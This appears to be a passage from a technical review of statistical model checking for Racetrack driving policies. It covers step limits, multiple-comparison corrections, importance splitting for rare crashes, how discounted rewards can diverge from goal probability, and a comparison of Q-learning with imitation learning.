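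Some methods detect when a run has entered a region of the model it can never leave. But they have to store the states the run has visited, possibly all of them, so they lose the low memory use that makes simulation attractive.

Gros and colleagues instead limit each run to 10,000 steps, far more than any sensible drive across these maps takes. In modes, a run that exceeds a step bound counts as 0. If the limit works the same way, the estimates are for reaching the goal or crashing within 10,000 steps, not for doing so eventually. This usually makes no practical difference, but it would for a network that keeps circling until it crashes, with a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step. Such a network is certain to crash eventually, yet about 37% of its runs would still be going at the limit, so the estimated crash probability would be about 0.63. More runs would not correct this error, because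 it comes from the step limit.

The analyst can see when this might be happening. If p̂ is 0.90 for the goal and 0.08 for a crash, 2% of the runs were unfinished. Apart from sampling error, the true goal probability is therefore between 0.90 and 0.92, and the true crash probability is between 0.08 and 0.10.

### A thousand cells at once

The guarantee applies to each estimate separately, but a map of a track contains hundreds. If a method only just met the guarantee, each estimate would have a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. A map of 1,000 cells would then have about 50 such errors on average, and almost certainly at least some. The Okamoto bound is conservative, however. Even if every cell had a true probability of 0.5, where errors are largest, 18,445 runs per cell would leave only about seven estimates off by more than 0.01.

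If all 1,000 estimates have to be right together, the simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among them. Each cell then gets κ = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the Okamoto formula gives

n ≥ ln(40,000) / 0.0002 ≈ 53,000

runs per cell, about 2.9 times as many as before. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works even if the errors are related. When every cell has its own independent runs, the slightly sharper Šidák correction applies, which asks for a confidence of 0.95^(1/1000) in each cell. It saves only about 130 of the 53,000 runs. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, faced the same problem when they extended modes to compare many policies on several objectives at once. They chose the Bonferroni correction throughout, since the alternative gains so little and is awkward when some estimates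 should get a larger share of the error than others. It is also the right choice for the goal and crash probabilities of a single cell if both come from the same runs.

Whether an analyst needs the joint guarantee, which covers all cells at once, depends on how the map is used. Estimates that miss the error bound usually miss it narrowly. With 18,445 runs per cell, the chance that any of 1,000 estimates is off by more than 0.02 is below 1 in 1,000. Sampling error therefore cannot plausibly explain a large area with a goal probability of 0.3 on a map that is otherwise near 0.9. The joint guarantee is needed when someone picks out the worst cell and quotes its crash probability. That cell may have been picked partly because its estimate was too high, and the single-cell guarantee applies only to a cell chosen in advance.

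### Crashes too rare to see

An error of 0.01 is small relative to a crash probability of 0.3, but the same error bound is useless for a network that crashes once in a million runs. An estimate of zero would satisfy that bound even if the network crashed once in 200 runs.

If n runs produce no crashes, they put an upper limit on the crash probability p. The probability that all n runs avoid a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Zero crashes in 18,445 runs therefore show only that the crash probability is below about 1.6 in 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a crash. Measuring a probability of that size to within 10% of its value would take nearly 400 million runs.

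The adaptive rule makes this worse because it stops earliest where everything looks safe. After 489 runs without a crash, the upper limit on the crash probability is still 0.6%. A network that crashes on average once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of completing 489 runs without a crash.

Rare-event simulation aims to get more information from the same amount of simulation. The tool modes offers a form of it called importance splitting, which saves runs that have come close to the rare event and continues each one many times. An importance function assigns every state a number for how close it is to the event, and modes divides these numbers into levels. In the default variant, called RESTART, a run that enters a higher level splits into several copies, which continue independently. If runs split into ten at each of three levels, a copy that reaches the event counts as 1/1,000 of a success,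 which keeps the estimate right on average.

A car in a narrow corridor with 20% noise illustrates a variant of splitting called fixed effort. The car is rolling at speed 1 towards a wall eight cells ahead, and the driver brakes at every step until it stops. It crashes only if braking fails eight times in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁸, about 2.6 in a million. The chance of seeing even one such crash in 18,445 ordinary runs is less than 5%. With fixed effort, the analyst makes every cell on the way to the wall a level. The tool starts 1,000 short runs in the first cell and records the share that reach the next, about 0.2. It then starts 1,000 more from that cell, and repeats this for each level. The product of the eight shares estimates the crash probability with a typical error of about 18%. This takes 8,000 short runs, while ordinary simulation would need around 12 million runs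 to be as precise.

Real models are less regular, but splitting can still save a lot of time. In the 2020 paper, Budde and colleagues estimated the failure probability of a redundant database system. When that probability was about one in a million, ordinary simulation took 816 seconds on a computing cluster and splitting took 13. When it was about one in 100 million, ordinary simulation had not finished after an hour, while splitting took under four minutes. But at a failure probability of 1.6%, splitting was slower, because failures were common enough to observe directly. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compares tools of this kind and includes a queueing model with an overflow probability of 9.23 in ten billion. The tool modes estimated it at 9.4 in ten billion within a minute, using settings chosen for that model.

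With splitting, a run can have more than two possible results, so neither the Okamoto bound nor the Clopper–Pearson interval applies, and modes must use the normal approximation instead. The estimate is still right on average, but its stated confidence is not guaranteed.

Importance splitting also depends on a good importance function. The modes tool can derive one automatically by exploring each automaton of the model separately and counting the steps from each of its states to the event. This may not work well in Racetrack because the track is stored in the collision automaton, so the vehicle automaton alone gives about the same distance to a crash wherever the car is. The 2024 comparison reports a related problem with two models of failing computer systems. The most likely failures needed only a few steps, and modes could not find a useful importance function, so it used ordinary simulation.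 Racetrack crashes are also often only a few steps away.

Gros and colleagues mention the problem of rare events but use ordinary runs for their maps. This is reasonable for networks that crash in at least several per cent of runs. For a much safer network, the analyst would probably have to write the importance function by hand, basing it, for example, on the car's speed and distance to the wall ahead.

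## The training reward and the probability it stands in for

DSMC evaluates a trained network by its goal probability, but the Saarland group trained its networks to maximize the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in a run. A network with a higher return usually has a higher goal probability too. When it doesn't, training favours the network that crashes more.

### How deep Q-learning trains a driver

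The group used deep Q-learning (DQN), a form of reinforcement learning that learns from trial runs and needs no expert. The set-up comes from Gros and colleagues' 2020 comparison with imitation learning, and *Tracking the Race* (Gros 2021), a master's thesis, gives the details.

Each of the network's nine outputs is an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that the car can expect if it chooses acceleration a in state s and the best accelerations afterwards. From step t on, the return is

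Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ·Rₜ₊₂ + γ²·Rₜ₊₃ + …,

where R is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay.

The estimates start out random. Every step of a trial run then supplies an experience, which consists of a state s, an acceleration a, a reward r and the next state s′. The training program compares the estimate Q(s, a) with the target

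y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′)

and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference. If the run has ended, the target is just r. Q′ is a second copy of the network that follows the first one slowly. Without it, every adjustment would also move the target, which can make training unstable.

On a dry road with a goal reward of 100, the best action has a value of 100 one step before the goal, 99 two steps before, and 98.01 three steps before. Value spreads backwards from the goal, so it cannot start spreading until a run has reached the goal.

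Successive steps of a run are similar, so they make poor training data when used in order. The program therefore stores up to 100,000 experiences in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples of them. Each adjustment to the network changes its estimates for many states at once, so it can handle some states that did not occur in training. In one of Gros's tests on Barto-small, a network drove the car to the goal from a standing start in a cell where the car had never stood still during training.

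The car also has to try out different accelerations, so in the first episode, or training run, it picks every one at random. After each episode the program multiplies the share of random choices by 0.999, down to a floor of 0.0001. About 37% of the choices are still random after 1,000 episodes and less than 1% after 5,000, and the share reaches its floor after about 9,200.

### Rewarding the goal probability itself

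The most direct reward would be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discount. A run's return would then be 1 if it reached the goal and 0 if not, so the expected return would equal the goal probability, and training would optimize the same quantity that testing measures.

In practice, this reward is too sparse. Until a run happens to reach the goal, every reward is 0 and the targets consist only of the network's initial guesses. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), a paper on using DSMC during training, describes such a reward as unsuitable for large state spaces.

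In Gros's experiments on a dry Barto-small, six networks that differed only in their random seed took between 825 and 3,282 episodes to reach the goal for the first time. By episode 3,282, only about 4% of the choices were still random. On the larger Barto-big, a network that always started from the start line did not reach the goal once in 20,000 episodes. A penalty for crashing gave these networks feedback from the first episodes on, but it taught the Barto-big network only to avoid walls. Starting episodes from random cells solved the problem, because some are close to the goal.

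Even with plenty of successes, the undiscounted reward gives the car no incentive to reach the goal quickly. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, point out that without a discount, the car may delay reaching the goal or avoid it altogether. If a parked car does nothing, its state doesn't change, so with γ = 1 the update target for doing nothing is the value of the best action in that state. Doing nothing therefore ties with setting off, and the car could stay parked forever even if every estimate were correct.

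Gros and colleagues therefore chose a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, between −50 and −20 for a crash, and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. They report that they picked these values because training worked well with them.

### What a crash should cost

Cars trained with heavier crash penalties stood still or drove in circles, while those trained with lighter ones crashed quickly.

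A car that parks or circles forever has a return of 0. A car that sets off gains 100 if it reaches the goal and loses the penalty P if it crashes. Without discounting, setting off has a positive expected return only if the chance of success is above P/(100 + P). An untrained network's chance is far below that, so its early experience favours staying put, and random choices have become rare by the time it might have learned to drive better. A policy that succeeds in most runs is well above the threshold, so a network that idles on a manageable track has failed to learn the best policy under the reward.

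Quick crashes are harder to explain, because any penalty above zero makes a crash worse than parking. They probably happen because a light penalty makes risky shortcuts more attractive. Suppose a driver is certain to reach the goal in 20 steps, and a shortcut would save five steps but might end in a crash on its first step. The last column of the table gives the highest crash risk at which the shortcut still has the better return.

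| Crash reward | Chance of success needed to beat parking | Crash risk worth taking to save five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 4.9% |
| −20 | 17% | 4.0% |
| −50 | 33% | 3.1% |
| −100 | 50% | 2.3% |

The differences in the last column are small for a single decision, but a run contains many decisions. Without a crash penalty, crashing earns no less reward than parking, so training does not steer a network away from walls until it has reached the goal.

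Gros ran a grid search over the crash reward, trying values from −100 to 0 while keeping the goal reward at 100. For each value, Gros trained six networks with different seeds on Barto-small and on Ring, and tested them with and without 10% noise.

On Barto-small, the crash penalty made little difference to networks that trained from random cells, although slightly fewer runs succeeded at −20 or lighter. It mattered far more for training from the start line, where success fell when the penalty was heavier than −60 on a dry road or −30 on a slippery one. Overall, penalties between −30 and −20 worked best. On Ring, which is narrower, −70 gave the most successes with random starts but made training from the start line fail. Training without a penalty was never a good choice on either map.

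Successful runs also became shorter as the penalty became lighter, which is consistent with the arithmetic on shortcuts. The thesis's conclusion that higher penalties make policies riskier is confusing because "higher" there means a lighter penalty, such as −20 rather than −50.

With only six networks per value, a single failed network can lower the average success rate by up to 17 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring values mean little. Gros could not explain the drop in success at −70 on Barto-small, which may be due only to an unlucky seed. The broader finding that two maps with identical rules needed different penalties is more secure.

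### A faster driver and a safer one

An invented example shows how the return can favour the worse driver. The crash reward is −50 and the discount factor 0.99. Policy A reaches the goal at step 20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes at step 10. Policy B reaches the goal at step 40 with probability 0.97 and otherwise crashes at step 20. Since the first reward is not discounted, a reward at step k counts 0.99^(k−1) times its face value:

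A: 0.9 · 100 · 0.99¹⁹ − 0.1 · 50 · 0.99⁹ ≈ 74.4 − 4.6 = 69.8

B: 0.97 · 100 · 0.99³⁹ − 0.03 · 50 · 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 65.5 − 1.2 = 64.3

Training would prefer A, which crashes more than three times as often as B.

The discount causes this. Without it, A would score 85 and B 95.5. If every run ends at the goal or in a crash, the undiscounted return is 150p − 50, where p is the probability of reaching the goal, so it always ranks drivers by that probability. Any other crash penalty would give the same order.

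A discount of 0.99 has the same effect on average as a 1% chance, after every step, that the run stops and earns nothing more. Training therefore penalizes slow driving as if it were itself dangerous, and B's 20 extra steps reduce its goal reward by 18%. This is partly justified, because a Racetrack driver is also supposed to be fast. But Gros ranks speed second to arriving safely, and a discounted sum cannot express that ranking, because a large enough gain in speed always outweighs some loss of safety.

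The discount also makes returns hard to compare between starting cells. A perfect driver scores about 68 from a cell where it needs 40 steps to reach the goal and 96 from one where it needs five, although its goal probability is 1 from both.

Gros ran a second grid search over discount factors from 0.5 to 1, again with six networks per value. At 0.5, a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.0002 instead of 100, and networks trained from the start line on Barto-small often failed to reach the goal. Those that succeeded took more steps than networks with a factor of 0.8, so heavier discounting did not reliably shorten runs. On Barto-small, 0.95 gave the most successes and 0.8 the shortest runs. On Ring, 0.95 and 0.99 gave the most successes with random starts, and 0.9 generally gave the shortest runs. However, no network trained from Ring's start line with noise learned the task with a factor above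 0.8.

With discount factors of 0.999 and 1, some networks seemed to learn the task and then forget it. Gros found that the estimated values had become lower near the goal than near the start, when they should be higher. According to the thesis, with almost no discount, all states drift towards the same value, and too few random choices remain for the network to recover. This fits the tie between parking and driving, but it doesn't explain why networks that trained from the start line on the slippery version of Barto-small did noticeably better with a factor of 1 than with 0.999.

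### What the training curve leaves out

Engineers usually monitor training by the average return over recent episodes, and often keep the network with the highest average. Gros, for example, saved the weights with the best average over 100 episodes. MoGym is a toolbox that connects training with DSMC. Its developers tested how well the average return reflects the goal probability. They trained networks with deep Q-learning, saved a copy every 1,000 episodes and estimated each copy's goal probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

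They did this for Racetrack and for cdrive.2, a model of a car that must cross a city with traffic lights without an accident. Both curves rose and then stayed fairly level, while the goal probability kept fluctuating. On cdrive.2 the swings were minor, since most copies were close to the optimum. On Racetrack some copies were nearly optimal and others reached the goal in only about 20% of runs. The best one reached it with a probability of 97.30%, against an optimum of 99.99%.

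The best copy for cdrive.2 had an estimated goal probability of 86.57%, slightly above the optimum of 86.45%. No policy can beat the optimum, so the excess is sampling error, and it is well within the permitted 0.01. Choosing the copy with the highest estimate makes an overestimate more likely, so an analyst should estimate that copy's goal probability again with fresh runs before quoting it.

Learning failed on two other models. The elevators model is about carrying coins to a certain floor in lifts that can fall, and firewire_dl describes how devices on a data connection elect a leader. The networks did reach the goal during training but could not generalize from it, so sparse rewards cannot be the whole explanation. The developers suspect that the problem lies in the actions, which in these models serve mainly to coordinate several automata. The networks also received only the models'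 global variables, so they may have lacked information they needed.

Most of the discrepancy in the bad Racetrack copies must have a cause other than the reward. With a goal reward of 100, a run that reaches the goal has a return of at most 100 and any other run at most 0, so the expected return cannot exceed 100 times the goal probability. A copy that succeeds in 20% of runs has a true expected return of at most 20, while one that succeeds in 97% and needs 30 steps gets more than 70. If the training episodes and the tests started from the same cells, measuring each copy's return separately would have revealed the bad ones. They were not visible in the curve because it averaged over 500 episodes, during which the network kept changing and made some choices at random.

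*PyDSMC* tests this point more cleanly. It trains networks on Racetrack and other tasks with different algorithms, and measures the return in separate runs without random exploration. The training curve mostly lay outside the 95% confidence interval of the measured return. It also peaked at a different time, so the network at that peak was substantially worse than the best one. Both curves show the return, so the choice of reward cannot explain the difference.

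Measuring the return properly would remove this error, but the conflict between policies A and B would remain because their returns of 69.8 and 64.3 are exact.

### Whether a better reward would help

Choosing better numbers for the reward would solve the problem for A and B, because B comes out ahead if the crash reward is below about −132 or the discount factor is above about 0.994.

But those thresholds depend on the two policies. If B needed 60 steps instead of 40, the crash reward would have to be below about −312. Gros's search stopped at −100, and training from the start line already suffered at much lighter penalties. With random starts on Barto-small, heavy penalties did little harm, so heavier ones may work on easy maps. Changing the discount factor looks more promising. Gros tested 0.99 and 0.999 but nothing in between, and a value such as 0.995 would put B ahead while staying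 below the values at which networks lost what they had learned. It would still favour a fast driver over a slightly safer one if the speed difference were large enough.

Other changes to the reward also have side effects. Gros tried a small penalty for every step and found that training converged less well. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* describes a penalty of 5 for each step in which the car stands still and does not try to accelerate. This discourages standing still but not driving in circles. These penalties can also add up to more than the penalty for crashing. After 11 such steps, the car has lost about 52 points, while a car that drives straight into a wall loses 50.

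Researchers have also developed methods that derive a reward from a temporal logic formula, such as one expressing the property that DSMC checks. For reaching the goal without crashing, *DSMC Evaluation Stages* finds that one such method leads to the same kind of reward as before, with a positive value at the goal, a negative value for a crash and zero elsewhere, so the conflict with goal probability remains.

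Reward shaping, a more serious candidate, adds small rewards along the way, for instance for getting closer to the goal. In the potential-based form, a function Φ gives every state a score, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s). These extras largely cancel out over a whole run, so with suitable treatment of the final states they do not change which policy is best. Shaping could make a sparse reward much easier to learn from, though someone has to design a good Φ for each task. It cannot fix the objective, because it preserves the ranking of the policies. A would still rank ahead of B under the discounted reward, and parking would still tie with driving under the undiscounted goal reward. Gros discusses shaping but tests random starts instead.

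In their 2025 paper, four years after the thesis, Gros and colleagues still trained Racetrack networks with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −20 for a crash, although they named goal probability as the real aim. A better reward can narrow the gap between the training objective and that aim, but measuring the improvement requires an estimate of the goal probability. The practical course is to train on the return and use DSMC estimates to choose among the saved networks, or also to guide the training itself.

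## Policies trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation compared

In imitation learning, an expert labels states with good actions and a network learns to reproduce the labels, without using a reward. In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Gros and colleagues trained Racetrack drivers by imitation and by deep Q-learning and tested them on the same tasks. The networks trained by imitation picked the best action more often but crashed far more often. The researchers suggest this is because the fastest routes pass close to walls, where a small mistake in copying the expert can cause a crash. That is plausible, but the expert also planned for a dry road while half of the test settings used a slippery one, and the experiment cannot separate these two possible causes.

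### An expert that minimizes steps

The expert was a version of A*, an algorithm that searches for shortest routes. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total length, which is the number of steps taken so far plus an optimistic estimate of the steps that remain. Every step counts equally, so the expert's action is the first move of a route that reaches the goal line in as few steps as possible. The search assumes that every acceleration works. Gros and colleagues counted optimal actions only in the settings without noise, because they thought the idea of an optimal action made no sense with noise.

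They built six data sets of about 100,000 labelled states each.

| Data set | States | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random cells with random velocities | One optimal action |
| 2 | All states on shortest routes from the start line, starting at rest | One optimal action |
| 3 | All states on shortest routes from random cells, starting at rest | One optimal action |
| 4 | All states on shortest routes from random cells, starting with random velocities | One optimal action |
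| 5 | As in set 1 | Every optimal action |
| 6 | As in set 1, but only states with a single optimal action | That action |

The training sets vary to address a known weakness of imitation. Supervised learning assumes that the training examples are independent and resemble the cases the network will later be used on, but each state a driver reaches depends on the decision before it. Set 1 covers the whole track evenly, including many states that no sensible driver would reach. Set 2 contains only states on the expert's routes, so a car that strays from them reaches states the network was not trained on.

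### How the drivers were trained

Passive imitation trains a policy only on a fixed data set. Gros and colleagues used six data sets to train 12 linear drivers, half by logistic regression and half by linear discriminant analysis. Both kinds of model score each acceleration by a weighted sum of the 15 inputs. They also trained neural networks of the same size as the Q-learning network, reducing the squared error between the outputs and the labels. They saved a copy of each network after each of its 20 passes through the data, which gave 120 networks.

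Active imitation goes back to the expert during training. The group used DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. On Racetrack it worked like this:

1. Train a first network on one of the six data sets.
2. Let the current network drive, and record the states it visits.
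3. Ask A* for the best action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data.
5. Train a network on the enlarged data set, and go back to step 2.

DAgger can also let the expert make some of the decisions in step 2, but here the network made them all. If it steered towards a wall, the next training round included the expert's actions for avoiding it. Twenty rounds added 100,000 states in total, and the six starting sets again produced 120 saved networks.

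The researchers trained the Q-learning networks in four settings, with the car starting either on the start line or in a random cell, and with or without noise. The reward for crashing was −50. They kept two networks from each setting, the one with the best average return over 100 episodes and the one at the end of training, for eight candidates in total.

### More optimal actions, more crashes

The group tested these drivers with plain simulation, not with the model checker modes. Each driver made 10,000 runs of at most 1,000 steps in each test setting. The slippery settings had 10% noise, and all drivers faced the same starting states. By the Okamoto bound, an estimate from 10,000 runs is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The paper shows only the best driver of each type.

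Every driver reached the goal in every run from the start line on a dry road. The table gives the share of successful runs in the other settings, as reported in Gros's master's thesis.

| Start | Road | Q-learning | DAgger | Passive network | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | Slippery | 99.27% | 64.24% | 47.61% | 51.22% | 40.16% |
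| Random cell, at rest | Dry | 100% | 92.37% | 57.10% | 49.51% | 24.32% |
| Random cell, at rest | Slippery | 99.28% | 76.67% | 47.79% | 46.04% | 22.86% |
| Random cell, random velocity | Dry | 65.05% | 60.04% | 42.95% | 38.02% | 16.02% |
| Random cell, random velocity | Slippery | 60.09% | 44.96% | 33.81% | 31.47% | 15.62% |

With noise, Q-learning reached the goal from the start line more than 1.5 times as often as DAgger and more than twice as often as the passive network. Almost no runs reached the step limit, so nearly all those that missed the goal ended in a crash. The low success rates for random starting velocities are partly unavoidable, because a car that starts at high speed right in front of a wall will crash whatever the policy does.

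The Q-learning driver also had the highest average return, although it took the most steps to reach the goal, more than even the linear models. The step count includes only successful runs, which lowers the average for drivers that fail on long or difficult routes. No runs fail from the start line on a dry road, but in the example that Gros and colleagues plot for that setting, the Q-learning route still differs most from the shortest one.

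The researchers then looked at single decisions. They called an action optimal if it belongs to a shortest route to the goal, fatal if it makes a crash unavoidable, and secure if it is neither. These are the shares for the three neural drivers, all without noise:

| Start | Driver | Optimal | Secure | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | Q-learning | 77.90% | 18.55% | 3.55% |
| | DAgger | 92.60% | 2.10% | 5.30% |
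| | Passive network | 98.85% | 1.05% | 0.10% |
| Random cell, at rest | Q-learning | 70.60% | 28.05% | 1.35% |
| | DAgger | 84.90% | 9.25% | 5.85% |
| | Passive network | 95.65% | 3.70% | 0.65% |
| Random cell, random velocity | Q-learning | 67.85% | 26.20% | 5.95% |
| | DAgger | 84.95% | 6.95% | 8.10% |
| | Passive network | 95.30% | 3.30% | 1.40% |

The passive network has the highest number of optimal actions and the lowest number of fatal ones in every setting. These counts alone suggest that it should be the safest policy.

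These shares of fatal choices can't describe the decisions behind the success rates. On a dry road, a car that starts at rest crashes only if the driver makes a fatal choice. The Q-learning driver never crashed when it started at rest from random cells, yet 1.35% of its counted choices were fatal. The passive network crashed in 42.9% of these runs. With about a dozen decisions per run, it would have to choose a fatal action about 4.6% of the time, which is seven times the share in the table. Either the counted actions come from states that the drivers did not reach on their own, or they come from different saved networks than those in the success table. In the first case, the passive network chose safe actions in the test states but drove into other states where it did not.

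### The near-the-wall argument

Gros and colleagues explain the crashes with an argument that has four premises:

- The shortest routes pass close to dangerous states, because they cut corners and brake as late as possible.
- The expert can drive this way because it never makes a mistake.
- A learned copy sometimes picks a different action from the expert.
- Close to a wall, a slightly different action can be fatal, while in open space the driver can correct it a step later.

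The copy therefore takes the expert's routes without the expert's precision, whereas the Q-learning driver takes longer routes that leave more room for mistakes. The researchers see support for this in how often the networks choose fatal actions. Q-learning and DAgger choose them more often than the passive network but crash less, so they presumably avoid the states in which they would choose badly.

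The last premise corresponds to a quantity in the theory of DAgger. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest increase in expected future cost that can result from one move that differs from the expert's, if the expert then takes over. If a trained policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that it visits itself, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most u·T·ε. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, u is close to 1 when the policy passes near walls at speed, and close to 0 when it only visits states from which the expert can recover.

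Passive imitation has a weaker guarantee, because the training only controls mistakes in the states that the expert visits. Ross and colleagues give a bound of T²·ε, where ε is now the share of disagreements in those states. The square appears because one mistake can lead to further costs at every later step. In Racetrack a car can crash only once per run, so a better bound is available. Until the first disagreement, the copy and the expert are in the same states, provided the same accelerations fail. The probability of any disagreement within T steps is at most T·ε, and the worst possible result is a crash. Therefore

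crash probability of the copy ≤ crash probability of the expert + T·ε.

On a dry road, the expert doesn't crash from a standing start, so all of the passive network's crashes there come from copying errors. These crashes were frequent when the car started from random cells, which supports the third and fourth premises. On a slippery road, the expert's crash probability also matters, but the study does not report it.

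### An expert that ignored the noise

In A* planning, a route counts as safe if it avoids the walls when every acceleration works. But at 10% noise, a car that must brake successfully three times in a row to stop before a wall has only about a 73% chance (0.9³) of doing so, even if the driver follows the expert perfectly. If a shortest route had four moments at which a failed acceleration would cause a crash, a perfect copy of the expert would reach the goal in 66% of runs. With seven such moments, it would do so in 48%. The results from the start line are close to these figures, at 64% for DAgger and 48% for the passive network. This calculation doesn't establish what caused the failures on the real track, but it shows that a planner that ignores noise could do this badly without any copying errors.

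The results from random cells at rest give some evidence on the two causes. The passive network crashed in 42.9% of runs on the dry road and 52.2% on the slippery one, so most of its crashes happened even without noise. For DAgger, noise raised the crash rate from 7.6% to 23.3%, which is consistent with the expert's advice being part of the problem. DAgger asks A* about many more states, which reduces copying errors, but every answer still assumes a dry road. Noise could also cause crashes indirectly, by pushing the car into states that the network handles badly.

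The bound for passive imitation supports the same conclusion. In the test states for the start line, the passive network missed the optimal action only 1.15% of the time. If it disagreed with the expert that rarely on the slippery road, copying errors could add at most about 17 percentage points to the crash probability over a run of 15 steps. The network crashed in 52.4% of runs, so the expert would have to crash in at least 35%. The 1.15% is the least certain part of this estimate, because Gros and colleagues measured it without noise and perhaps in states that the expert would rarely reach.

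The researchers write that all the methods try to reach the goal as soon as possible without hitting a wall, but that their objectives are not completely equivalent. This matters for the comparison because Q-learning could train on the slippery road, while the policies trained by imitation learned from labels that contained no information about noise. In Q-learning, every crash after a failed acceleration lowered the estimated value of the risky state.

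Q-learning would not obviously teach a driver to allow for its own mistakes either. Its training target assumes that the driver will take the best available action at every later step, so with exact values, a state next to a wall is worth no less just because the network might make a mistake there. With a discount and no noise, the exact solution would be a shortest route, like the ones A* finds. The Q-learning driver's caution must therefore come from the noise, from inexact estimates that spread the low value of a crash to nearby states, or from both.

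### Unequal budgets and selected drivers

Gros and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving all the networks the same size and similar limits on data. A passive network learned from 100,000 labelled states. DAgger added 100,000 to its starting set, so it had about twice as many. Q-learning could keep 100,000 experiences in memory, but in the paper they allowed it 100,000 episodes, which would be a million experiences at ten steps per episode. The training curves in the thesis cover only 10,000 episodes, which would give about as many experiences as there were labels.

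Equal numbers of labels and experiences would still not give the two methods equal information, because a label contains the result of a complete search for the goal, while an experience records only a single step. More labels would probably not have helped much, since the full table for Barto-big has only about 120,000 entries and 100,000 states is already a large sample.

Comparing only the best network of each type favours types with more candidates. There were 120 passive imitation networks and 120 DAgger networks but only eight Q-learning networks, so this selection probably helped imitation and does not explain why Q-learning won. It also hides how reliable each method is. A typical Q-learning network might be much worse than the best one, since networks saved during a single training run can perform very differently on Racetrack.

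The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, may matter as well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical paper on passive imitation, notes that experiments showing an advantage for DAgger usually do not isolate the effect of the loss. The Racetrack study used squared error throughout. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026), Müller, Oster and colleagues trained networks to predict action values from a planner's solutions. Ordinary supervised training worked poorly because the networks did not learn to tell the planner's actions from the alternatives. Adding terms to the loss that enforced this distinction fixed the problem.

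### An experiment that would separate the causes

The first step would be to test the A* expert itself on the slippery road. DSMC could estimate its probability of reaching the goal, and mcsta could compute that probability exactly on a small map. If the expert crashed about as often as the policies that imitate it, its dry-road planning would explain most of their failures. If it rarely crashed, the failures would come from copying errors.

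The second step would be to train copies of a better expert. Value iteration finds the actions most likely to reach the goal under 10% noise, and among these the expert should choose the ones that reach it soonest, since otherwise it might stop moving. Researchers would then train passive and DAgger copies of both experts with the same states, loss and number of labels, using many random seeds. They would report results for every network, not only the best.

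Testing these copies without noise would separately check the argument about driving near walls. Neither expert crashes from a standing start when there is no noise, so every crash from there would come from a copying error. The noise-aware expert has to leave room for failed accelerations. If its copies crash less often than the A* copies but deviate from their expert just as often, the extra room must be protecting them.

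Q-learning needs a similar comparison. The 2020 study included networks trained without noise but did not report their results separately. If these networks also reached the goal in about 99% of runs on the slippery road, experience with noise could not be the reason for Q-learning's success. To compare the methods at equal budgets, researchers could plot the goal probability against both the number of simulated steps and the computing time, including the time A* takes to produce labels.

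The comparison could also vary which states the expert labels. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random disturbances to the expert's actions during demonstrations, at a level that matches the learner's likely errors, so the learner sees how the expert recovers from small mistakes. On Racetrack, this would show whether passive imitation mainly lacks examples of recovery. But the expert, A*, would still plan each recovery without accounting for the noise in Racetrack.

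### Copying an expert that accounts for chance

No later study has run this whole experiment on Racetrack, but several cover parts of it. In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) used the kind of expert that the 2020 comparison lacked. Their first task was Frozen Lake, where a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes. They used the probabilistic model checker Storm to compute the expert policy, choosing, among the policies most likely to reach the target, one that takes the fewest steps on average.

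Across 1,000 random layouts, this expert reached the target in 93% of games, and a network trained on 760,000 of its decisions did so in 81%. Copying errors therefore lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, even though the expert took the slippery ice into account. A second expert, based on a search with random simulations, won 77% of games and its copy won 69%, so the copy of the better expert did better than the weaker expert. The 12-point loss may overstate the loss on a single racetrack, because the first network had to handle layouts it had not seen before. The study also has no expert that ignores slipping, so it can't show how much accounting for slipping contributes.

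The researchers' version of DAgger, sharp DAgger, lets the trained network play and compares its score for each action with the expert's. It adds a state to the training data only if the scores differ by more than a set amount, so new examples concentrate on what the network gets wrong. They decide when to stop by using statistical model checking to estimate how well the network plays. They don't rely on agreement with the expert because a policy can match the expert in every state except one and still walk into a hole there.

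The choice of training states made a large difference in their second task, the video game Pac-Man. A network trained on 515,000 states from sharp DAgger won 64% of games, while one trained on the same number of random states won 15%. The expert won 87%, so even the network trained on well-chosen states fell considerably short of it. Three of the six Racetrack data sets also consist of random states.

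Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, come closest to testing whether the expert's aim is the problem. In their task, patients call a clinic and must be assigned to doctors before it is known who will call later. They trained the same kind of network on about 400,000 decisions from each of several experts. One expert plans for a single assumed future, much as A* plans for a road without noise. Another samples up to 30 possible futures and looks for a decision that works well across them.

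The copy of the single-future expert had an average cost of 1,962, and the copy of the 30-future expert had a cost of 1,679, about 14% less. The second copy performed almost as well as the 30-future expert itself, which had a cost of 1,647. Switching from passive imitation to DAgger improved these two copies by less than 1%, compared with 8.5% when the expert knew in advance which patients would call.

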